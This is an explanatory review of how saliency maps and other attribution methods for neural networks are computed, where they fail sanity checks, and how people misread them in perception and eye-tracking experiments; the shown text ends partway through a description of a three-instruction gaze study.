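# How people interpret saliency maps and other pictures of what a neural network uses

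## What attribution pictures show and how reviewers are tested

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs or scans into classes, it is usually a heatmap over the image, bright where the contribution was large. An attribution method is the procedure that gives each part of the input a score, and the map displays these scores. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults, clinicians to check a diagnosis that software suggests, and auditors to decide whether a system is fit for use. A reviewer is anyone, trained or not, who inspects such a picture to judge the model.

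One fault reviewers hope to catch is reliance on a spurious signal, a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Suppose a hospital with many pneumonia patients prints its own tag in the corner of every X-ray. A network can predict pneumonia well by recognising the tag. A heatmap should reveal this with a bright spot on the tag, but that depends on how the method computes the attribution scores, how the software draws them and what the reviewer concludes from the drawing.

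### From a class score to a heatmap

Most maps come about in four steps:

1. The software runs the image through the network and takes the score for one class, say "greyhound", before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
2. The attribution method computes a number for each pixel, often one for each of its three colour values.
3. The software merges the colour values into a single number per pixel.
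4. It rescales these numbers, turns them into colours and lays the result over the image.

The simplest method is the plain gradient. If $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, the map is

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel changes very slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) started from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels.

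Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the gradient can swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart, and proposed an average over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Setting $\sigma$ to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well on the photographs tested, judging by eye because nobody had a correct map to compare with. Beyond 50 copies, the picture hardly changed.

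A gradient can also vanish where it matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it plainly raised. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

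$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest. Its average of 0.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness. But because of the factor $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that, with methods that multiply by the input, a black ball on a white background will never be highlighted if black counts as zero.

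*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward calculation at an image network's last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image one learned pattern occurred. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero. On some common networks of the time, the result was only 14 by 14 cells. Software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so the soft outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes more from the enlargement than from the network.

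Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it backwards, layer by layer. At each step, a unit's share is split among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. Several variants use different rules for the division. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It cuts the image into patches, hides random sets of them, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the patches still visible. Each patch's weight is its score.

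Two other methods matter for the experiments below. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces crisp pictures that look like line drawings. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this picture by the Grad-CAM blob.

### What the display removes

Reviewers see a heatmap of rescaled scores, never the original scores. Three image regions might have scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in one network, and 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001 in another. Dividing each set by its largest score gives 1, 0.125 and 0.125 in both cases, so the two heatmaps are identical even though the contributions differ by a factor of a hundred.

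This kind of rescaling is routine. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists scaling to the range from 0 to 1 as a step in Grad-CAM. Reviewers can therefore use colours to compare regions within one picture, but they can compare how strongly two models depend on a region only if the maps share a scale that the reviewers can read.

Maps also often show the absolute values of scores, so a reviewer can't tell a pixel that lowered the class score from one that raised it. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs, possibly because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background produces positive ones. They also capped the scores at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

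### A wrong model, an unfaithful map, a misreading

A review can go wrong for three reasons. The model may be wrong, for example because it uses the hospital tag and ignores the lungs. The map may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what the model computes, for example when it highlights the tag only because the tag is bright. Or the reader may misread a faithful map. For example, chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment, are a known spurious signal in X-ray classifiers. If the network responds to a tube, a faithful heatmap will highlight the chest, and a reader may take this as evidence that the network recognised disease.

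A plausible map is one that looks right to a person. A map can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse, and a reviewer who sees only the map can directly judge only its plausibility. Faithfulness is hard to test even with full access to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or side effects of altering the data. For instance, a common faithfulness test covers the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score drops. The score may drop because those pixels mattered, or because the network never saw partly covered photographs during training.

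In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back toward the input until nothing learned remained. They recomputed the maps after each stage. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed practically the same throughout, so these two methods could not have been showing what the network had learned.

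With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible through several stages of randomizing the network's layers, and rank correlations between absolute scores also indicated that the map remained similar to the original. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The usual display hides this change in the signs.

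In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were more than 95% accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that many of these pictures looked sensible even though the networks could only guess on new images. Adebayo and colleagues also compared some of the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, and found a striking likeness. Experiments with deliberately faulty models can test whether people notice that something is wrong when they see maps from a re-initialised network.

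Later work found limits to what the re-initialisation test can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. It found maps that picked out the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network, and some of the 2018 results reversed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. First, a map of pure noise gets the best possible score on the similarity measure, because it resembles nothing, including its own earlier version. Second, a faithful map may stay the same in places because the lower layers keep their weights. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after. When they tested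 the maps by covering parts of images instead, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of the order in the re-initialisation test.

So the test can show that a method ignores the model, but it is a poor way to rank methods. Researchers still use it with that reservation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialises the last three layers of a network as a complementary check and cites the test's shortcomings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers.

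### Do maps follow the model or the image?

In a well-known 2019 study, a research team reported that LRP maps of a classifier for horse pictures highlighted a photographer's watermark, which happened to appear mostly on one class. Many readers took this as proof that attribution methods can reveal what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

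The experiment used three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the informative watermark clearly used it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on images watermarked in the same way and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

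The researchers then ran every network on the same test images with and without the mark, and computed maps with Integrated Gradients, two LRP variants and two other methods. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance with the mark and about average importance without it, regardless of which collection the network was trained on. The presence of the mark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while training on informative rather than uninformative watermarks accounted for at most 3%. The watermark received the most importance in maps of networks trained without watermarks.

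In one variation, the team reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs look the same to a person, and the networks classified them about equally well. Yet with Gradient SHAP and one LRP variant, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. These methods evidently respond to the size of the numbers that encode the pixels, which is especially hard to reconcile with the usual reading of heatmaps.

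Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous features drive the maps whether or not they inform the task. The evidence is strong for the methods they tested, but the study covers only one type of convolutional network and default settings, and it leaves out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which had both passed the 2018 tests. The importance measure uses absolute values, so it would miss a difference in sign between the networks. Informative watermarks consistently received more importance than uninformative ones, but the difference was far too small to see. Because a watermark is highlighted in the maps of both faulty and sound networks, a reviewer can't use the highlighting to tell them apart.

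### Where, without what or why

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map shows only where in the input the scores are high, not what pattern the network responded to there or why that pattern counted towards the class. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that a map from their own method, Grad-CAM, can find the cat in a photograph but doesn't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over other cats. The cat's stripes, ears and fur colour are all in the same place, so highlighting that place doesn't show which of them mattered.

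*Saliency Maps* discusses a photograph of ramen that a network correctly classified as "soup bowl" with 50% probability. SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights an egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on eggs together with chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients, but the pictures are not enough to tell.

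A saliency map has one number per pixel, so it cannot show that two regions mattered only in combination. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to the input with value 1, while Shapley-Shubik, an older rule from economics, assigns half to each. Both sets of scores add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. A reader could not tell from either set that the output is the smaller of the two inputs.

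Some explanations use a network's internal features to try to show what it responded to, which saliency maps leave out. An internal feature is a unit, or a direction in the network's activity, that becomes active for a recurring pattern such as stripes or wheels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early technique for displaying the inputs that excite individual feature maps at any layer. Concept-based explanations build on this idea by showing both which pattern the network responded to and where it occurs in the image. They often show the pattern through a row of example snippets that activate the same feature, and the reader must then work out what the snippets have in common. More recent work often extracts the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split another network's activity into many parts.

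### Two kinds of task and a control group

Experiments give people different kinds of tasks, and the difference is easy to miss in a headline result. In an AI-focused task, the person judges the model, for example by predicting its output on a new image or looking for a defect. In an image-focused task, the person judges the image with the model's help, as when a radiologist uses a heatmap while deciding whether a scan shows a fracture. She may do this well by ignoring a bad map, so her accuracy is weak evidence of whether she could have told that the model was faulty.

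Both designs need a no-explanation control, meaning a group or round in which people do the same task with the same information except for the map. Without one, success is weak evidence that the map helped, because people can often guess a classifier's answer from the photograph alone. They recognise a dog and expect the model to recognise it too. In an image-focused task, the control group should also see the model's answer. Otherwise, any improvement might come from seeing the answer rather than the map. If participants predict the model correctly 70% of the time with maps and 68% without, the measured benefit of the maps is two percentage points, before allowing for chance.

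The task framing, which is what the experimenter tells people beforehand, is also part of the design. Someone whose instructions mention hospital tags is taking a different test from someone who is told only that the software reads X-rays.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

When the task is to find faulty models, a reviewer's performance is measured by the hit rate, which is the share of faulty models they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models they flag. The hit rate alone can make reviewers who flag more models look better, since someone who flags every model scores 100%.

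Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The idea is that each model leaves the reviewer with some impression of faultiness. Impressions vary, but faulty models give stronger ones on average, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

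$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound. Moving the threshold changes both rates and leaves d′ where it was.

Consider two reviewers who each examine 100 faulty and 100 sound models:

| | Cautious reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
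|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Sound models flagged | 40 | 80 |
| z of hit rate | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| z of false-alarm rate | −0.25 | 0.84 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 120 | 110 |

The suspicious reviewer catches 30 more defects but is slightly worse at telling defective models from sound ones. Most of the extra catches come from a lower threshold for flagging a model, which also leads the reviewer to wrongly flag more sound ones.

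Which reviewer an organisation would rather employ depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how common faults are. If a missed defect could injure a patient and a false alarm takes an afternoon to check, the suspicious reviewer's 90 hits may justify the 80 false alarms. Among 1,000 models of which 100 are faulty, the suspicious reviewer would flag 810 and be right about one time in nine, while the cautious reviewer would flag 420 and be right about one time in seven. An experiment that shows participants only faulty models cannot measure a false-alarm rate, so it cannot show which reviewer is preferable or what share of flags would be right.

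## Perception experiments on what a highlighted region is taken to mean

To check a model with a saliency map, a reviewer has to see where the colour is and how strong it is, then decide what this implies about the model. The experiments in this section test how people do this. Participants did not have to find a faulty model, so the experiments yield no hit rates or false-alarm rates. Most date from 2017 to 2023 and use classifiers of that period, but several of the results concern how people read colours and words, which newer networks do not change.

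### Does the colour cover the object?

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people only whether a map lined up with an object in a photograph. They used Grad-CAM maps of an image classifier and deliberately picked maps that fitted the object badly or halfway, because they expected the style of display to matter little when the match was obvious. The maps came in three types:

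- Overestimating maps covered at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of the highlighted area lay on it.
- Underestimating maps lay at least 75% on the object but covered at most 25% of it.
- Partial maps fell between 35% and 65% on both counts.

The 90 participants were college students and people recruited online, in three groups of 30. One group saw heatmaps, another saw contour lines like those on a hiking map, and the third saw binary masks, which show only the area above a threshold. Each person judged 60 maps, 20 of each type. For each map, they saw the photograph with the object outlined and nine versions of the map drawn with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold. They ticked all the versions that captured the object, or none. The instructions were to check that the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic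 parts.

People were more tolerant of maps that coloured areas outside the object than of maps that missed parts of it. Overestimating maps received an average of 3.59 ticks out of nine, and underestimating maps 2.41. People were most tolerant of overestimation in contour displays (4.24 ticks) and heatmaps (3.90), and less so in binary masks (2.63).

The style of display had no significant effect by itself, but it began to matter as the fit improved. Zhao and colleagues measured fit, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the area that the highlight and the object share divided by the area that they cover together. For every increase of 0.1, contour displays gained about 0.85 ticks, heatmaps 0.80 and masks 0.44. The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, although participants found contours more tiring. A participant who saw heatmaps gave one map of a polar bear six ticks, while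 a participant who saw masks gave it three. The heatmap participant apparently disregarded the dim areas around the bear and overlooked a dark band across its waist, which cut the bear in two in the mask.

For overestimating maps, people preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the visible area so that it fits the object better. The choice of threshold can therefore change a reader's judgment of a map even when the scores and the model stay the same. People also accepted maps with a few concentrated bright areas more readily than maps with scattered ones, especially among overestimating maps.

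This tolerance for spill is a problem for anyone looking for spurious signals, because a hospital tag or watermark usually lies outside the object. Participants accepted maps with spill more often even though they had been instructed to check for it. But they were judging a picture, and nobody had told them that colour on the background could indicate a fault.

A tick also does not show whether the model was right. For each photograph, the researchers computed maps for the five classes that the network scored highest, so a map that fits a dog neatly may belong to a class other than "dog". Concluding from colour on the dog that the network recognised a dog is a further inference, which this experiment did not test.

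### How important was this word?

Heatmaps for text classifiers colour each word according to its score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these colours as intended. They showed 50 paid online crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews and told them that a model had classified the sentiment. The workers rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model.

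Because the colours were random, any systematic difference in the ratings of equally red words must come from the reader or the display. With a real model, a long word such as "terrible" would tend to be dark red, and nobody could separate the influence of its length from that of its colour. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates the influence of each property of a word while allowing for the others and for each participant's rating habits.

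The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, so people were mostly reading the scale as intended. But several other properties shifted the ratings too:

- **Length.** Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. The likely reason for the rise is that the software colours the box behind the word, and a longer word gets a bigger box.
- **Company.** A word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were redder, and words in long sentences received lower ratings.
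- **Meaning.** Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than mild ones with the same colour.
- **Time.** Ratings crept upwards over the 150 sentences.

Some of these effects also appeared in other settings. In a German version with 25 participants and a supposed fact-checking model, the effects of word length, sentence length and time reappeared, and capitalised words also seemed more important to participants. A third study with 60 participants replaced the random colours with Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment model. Word length and rank within the sentence still had an effect.

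The effect of meaning is the most troubling for model checking. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people replace the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier one of what would matter to them. One participant gave a red full stop a rating of only 3, commenting that it was unclear why a full stop would be important. A reviewer should catch a model that relies on full stops, but a reader who discounts the red full stop as implausible ignores the evidence that the model does so.

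Because of the effect of rank, readers may not use a shared colour scale when they compare maps. In this experiment, every sentence had the same scale, but people still judged each word by its neighbours. One participant gave "Love" in "Love Hop City" a middling rating because another word was much darker.

In the third study, the researchers also tried two remedies. The first replaced the colours with small bar charts, with a bar of the same width for each word and a fixed top and bottom. This removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank, which the researchers had hoped the fixed reference points would also remove. The second used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened them to compensate. This removed the upward drift over the session but introduced a different distortion by word length, about as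 bad as the original. Most of the other effects remained under both remedies. Correcting the colours also means that a reader who takes them literally gets the wrong scores.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at whether a word's colour changes how important the adjacent word seems, as with "New" and "York" in "New York". The study used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. In one group, 64 participants saw random colours. In the other, 36 saw colours based on scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The earlier effects of word length, capitalisation, grammatical role and time appeared again in both groups.

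With random colours, the perceived importance of a moderately coloured word shifted towards that of its left-hand neighbour if the two formed a phrase. A darker "New" made "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important next to a dark one. With SHAP scores, however, the influence within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour, and its direction depended on how strongly the rated word was coloured. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on one another. They present the result as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, English text with coloured words read by laypeople, and that is about as much as the evidence supports. The exact pattern is too unstable to correct for, but the results cast doubt on colouring the parts of a phrase separately.

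### Recognising a scene from 5% of it

The studies so far concern where the colour is and how strong it looks, but a reader also has to recognise what the highlighted region shows. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this recognition by blacking out all but the highest-scoring 5% of a photograph. Participants saw a label such as "desert" for one second, then saw the remaining pieces and pressed a key to say whether they matched the label.

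The 60 photographs showed lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. Four procedures selected the visible pieces. Two were attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, applied to the same network. XRAI splits an image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores. The other two procedures relied on data from people in an earlier study. One used their eye movements while they classified the photographs, and the other used the areas they outlined as most relevant.

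In a first experiment with 24 participants, a wrong label could come from any of the other five classes. This made some trials too easy, since a dark square may be hard to identify but is clearly not part of a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore paired each scene only with its closest alternative, for instance an office with a dining room. The error rates in the second experiment were:

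| Source of the visible pieces | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Human outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Neither attribution method was better for every kind of scene. Grad-CAM did worst on lighthouses and windmills, where it often uncovered the base of the building and hid the more distinctive upper part. For indoor scenes, it was as good as the human selections because it tended to include objects that helped identify the scene, such as the dishes on a dining table. XRAI tended to select single regions with clear edges, such as a table leg, a window or a computer screen, which were hard to interpret without their surroundings. People also took longer with XRAI, averaging 1.29 seconds per indoor scene against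 0.98 with Grad-CAM. For landscapes, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from any of the other three.

These figures compare ways of selecting pieces, but they cannot show that any of the maps is useful. As Müller and colleagues point out, the experiment had no condition without an explanation, and people would obviously have done better with the whole photograph.

These experiments also measure how recognisable the uncovered pieces of an image are, which is different from faithfulness. If a network identifies offices by the edge of a monitor, a faithful map would uncover a dark rectangle. Participants would struggle to recognise it, and the method would score badly even though its map was accurate.

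The researchers also gave the pieces to the network itself. With 5% of an indoor scene visible, it never ranked the correct class in its top five, whichever procedure had selected the pieces, while people had an error rate of only 6% with the Grad-CAM pieces. The comparison is uneven, because the network had to choose among 365 classes and was trained on photographs without black masks, while people only had to accept or reject one label. Still, a person who recognises a dining room from the plates cannot assume that the plates were enough for the network. For lighthouses and windmills, the network did best with the human outlines. It ranked the correct class in its top five for 80% of those photographs, compared with 50% when its own XRAI maps selected the pieces and 30% when its Grad-CAM maps did.

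### Ratings of how good a map is

An easier way to evaluate maps is to ask people how good they are. In a third experiment by Müller and colleagues, 32 of the participants rated how well each set of pieces showed its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings largely followed the error rates. For objects, XRAI received 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7, while for indoor scenes Grad-CAM received 7.2 and XRAI 4.5. So ratings can be a fair guide to how recognisable the highlighted content is.

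Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, compared people's ratings of Grad-CAM and LIME maps with a fixed standard. They found that both the type of error a model made and the way the software displayed the explanation biased the ratings. People can therefore rate two maps differently even when the maps are equally good by that standard.

The standard also came from people, though indirectly. Ten crowd workers marked the areas of each image that best represented the object, and the researchers combined their markings into a graded mask, with higher values where more workers agreed. A map's score is its average difference from this mask. The scoring can be repeated at no cost and does not depend on a rater's mood, but it favours maps that match what people expect to see. The researchers trimmed each mask to the object's outline, so a map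 that correctly showed a network's reliance on the background would count as wrong. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark assumes the explanations are already faithful and does not test whether they are.

### The photograph or the caption?

To test whether people draw the right conclusion about a model, an experimenter needs to know what the model used. To make this possible, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written across the bottom. In one training set, the caption always named the object. In others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. A network could learn to classify by the photograph, the caption or both.

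The researchers then tested the networks on photographs without captions. The more a network's accuracy dropped, the more it had relied on the caption. For cabs, the photograph mattered more than the caption in every network, even the one trained with captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, which of the two mattered more varied from one network to another.

Fifty crowd workers saw maps from either the network trained with entirely correct captions or the one trained with entirely random ones. Each worker did six tasks, covering the three classes with two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the photograph and the caption were to the model, and rated their confidence in the answer.

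The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Fifty people did six tasks each, and 300 judgements are too few to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points, but a reviewer would hardly want to rely on a benefit that small.

The two kinds of saliency map disagreed about the same network, and whenever one led people to the right answer, the other did not. Even a perfectly careful reader would have ended up near 50%, so the result does not show that people cannot read saliency maps. For the cab class and the network trained with correct captions, people rated the caption as more important, although the network had relied more on the photograph. They may have just reported where they saw the colour. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues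 makes this more likely, since a caption is also a conspicuous mark.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues measured the maps and their readers only together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the failure. Separating them would have required a further question, such as which area was brighter. The researchers ran the experiment to show the need for their own alternative, which scores a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept such as stripes. Those scores agreed with the caption-free test, but the crowd workers never saw them, so the experiment provides no evidence that people would have interpreted them correctly.

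A reader has to see where the colour is and then infer what the model used, and these two steps fail for different reasons. A better display can help with the first step, as bar charts did for word length. The inference also depends on whether the map is faithful to the model. Kim and colleagues knew what their networks relied on because they had measured accuracy again without the captions, but the crowd workers had only the pictures.

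## Eye-tracking and missed-object experiments on where viewers look

Kim and colleagues' caption experiment did not record which parts of the maps people looked at, so a wrong answer could have come from someone who studied both the photograph and the caption or from someone who never looked at the caption. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) acknowledges that its own experiments implicitly assumed participants would look at all explanations with equal care, an assumption that eye-tracking can check.

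### What eye-tracking measures

An eye-tracker uses a camera to estimate where a person is looking. When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to the next. Researchers call each rest a fixation. Dwell time is the total duration of the fixations within an area, such as a scan or a box of text. Some studies also count how often the gaze moves from one area to another.

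Software draws a heatmap of someone's gaze by placing a blurred spot at every fixation, usually a stronger one for a longer fixation, and adding the spots up. *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024) calls the result a saliency map, which is confusing because pictures of attribution scores have the same name and look much the same. Below, "gaze heatmap" means the picture of where people looked.

Dark areas mean different things in saliency maps and gaze heatmaps. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* that a standard image network processes every part of an image equally thoroughly, so a dark area in its saliency map is one that was processed but contributed little to the output. People see sharply only near the point they fixate, so a dark area in a gaze heatmap is one that nobody examined in detail.

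Even so, fixations are an imperfect record of what people use. People can recognise a desert at a glance, without moving their eyes, so they may rely on parts of a picture that they never fixate. They also fixate places where they expect to find something but don't. And they can look at an object without noticing it, as many of the radiologists did in an experiment described below.

### Gaze on a model's explanation

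Few studies record where people look while a model's explanation is on the screen. One of them, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tracked dermatologists' eyes as they diagnosed skin lesions with software. Each of the 76 participants judged 16 magnified images, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. In the first round, they saw each image with the software's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an added explanation that named the visual characteristics the software had detected and outlined where they were. About two thirds of the participants were tracked by webcam at their own computers, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracker.

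The average number of fixations per image was as follows:

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the software | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the software. Chanda and colleagues suggest that disagreement prompts a closer look. But a difficult lesion could cause both the disagreement and the extra fixations. In the first round, images that divided the dermatologists attracted slightly more fixations, although the correlation was 0.14.

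Participants made two or three more fixations per image in the second round. This is weak evidence that they examined the explanations closely, because the screen had more on it and the round with explanations always came second. The main results also give only one count per image, which doesn't separate fixations on the lesion from fixations on the explanatory text. Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rounds for images that the software got wrong, which are the most relevant images for model checking.

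The study also shows why raw fixation counts are hard to interpret. When dermatologists agreed with the software in the first round, the webcam recorded an average of 8.2 fixations and the dedicated device 19.4. Different people used each device, but Chanda and colleagues attribute the gap to tracking accuracy. The gaze analysis covers 753 of the 1,216 readings per round that 76 people with 16 images each would produce. More experienced dermatologists also tended to make fewer fixations, so a low count may reflect skill rather than carelessness.

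In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) mainly asked whether people return to the evidence when the software is wrong. Their 56 participants, who ranged from medical students to attending physicians, judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in six cases. Half of the participants could click to open an evidence card that described which region to check and what to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung.

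When the recommendation was wrong, participants with access to the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the X-ray more often and looked at the X-ray for longer. These gaze shifts are better evidence of checking than a total fixation count because they record returns to the image, but they don't show that participants found the error. The card also described where to look in words and contained no heatmap. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, so the card could not reflect a model's computation. The result supports giving people specific things to check, but it provides little evidence about whether they would check a saliency map.

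Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used a third kind of display, boxes drawn around suspected nodules. Their pilot study tracked the gaze of three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, using deliberately imperfect boxes. With only three readers, the study could try out the method but not establish how radiologists in general respond to such boxes.

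Text, outlines and boxes all differ from a heatmap of attribution scores. A reader can tell whether a region is inside an outline, but a heatmap fades gradually. None of these three studies shows whether people inspect the faint parts of a heatmap or go straight to the brightest spot.

### Comparing gaze with a saliency map

Another design compares a saliency map with a heatmap of where people looked on the same photograph without the map. Because these viewers don't see the map, the design cannot show how people read an explanation. In *Visual explanation of black-box model* (2021), five people looked at 100 photographs for three seconds each and identified the object. *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares Grad-CAM maps with gaze heatmaps from 49 participants.

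Some researchers nevertheless judge saliency maps by how well they match gaze heatmaps. According to *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, a review of the field, strong alignment between the two validates the interpretability of a model's predictions. This goes too far, because if a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map should not match where radiologists look. The benchmark that Mohseni and colleagues built from people's markings has the same problem.

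There is also no single human standard to compare with, because the regions people select depend on what the experimenter asks them to do.

### One set of photographs, three instructions

Müller and colleagues tested this with 25 people and the 60 photographs that they later used in the experiment on recognising a scene from 5% of it. The eye movements and outlines they collected here supplied the human selections for that experiment. Everyone went through the photographs three times:

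1. They pressed a key to classify each scene while the eye-tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze.
2. They classified it again, but now deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their decision.
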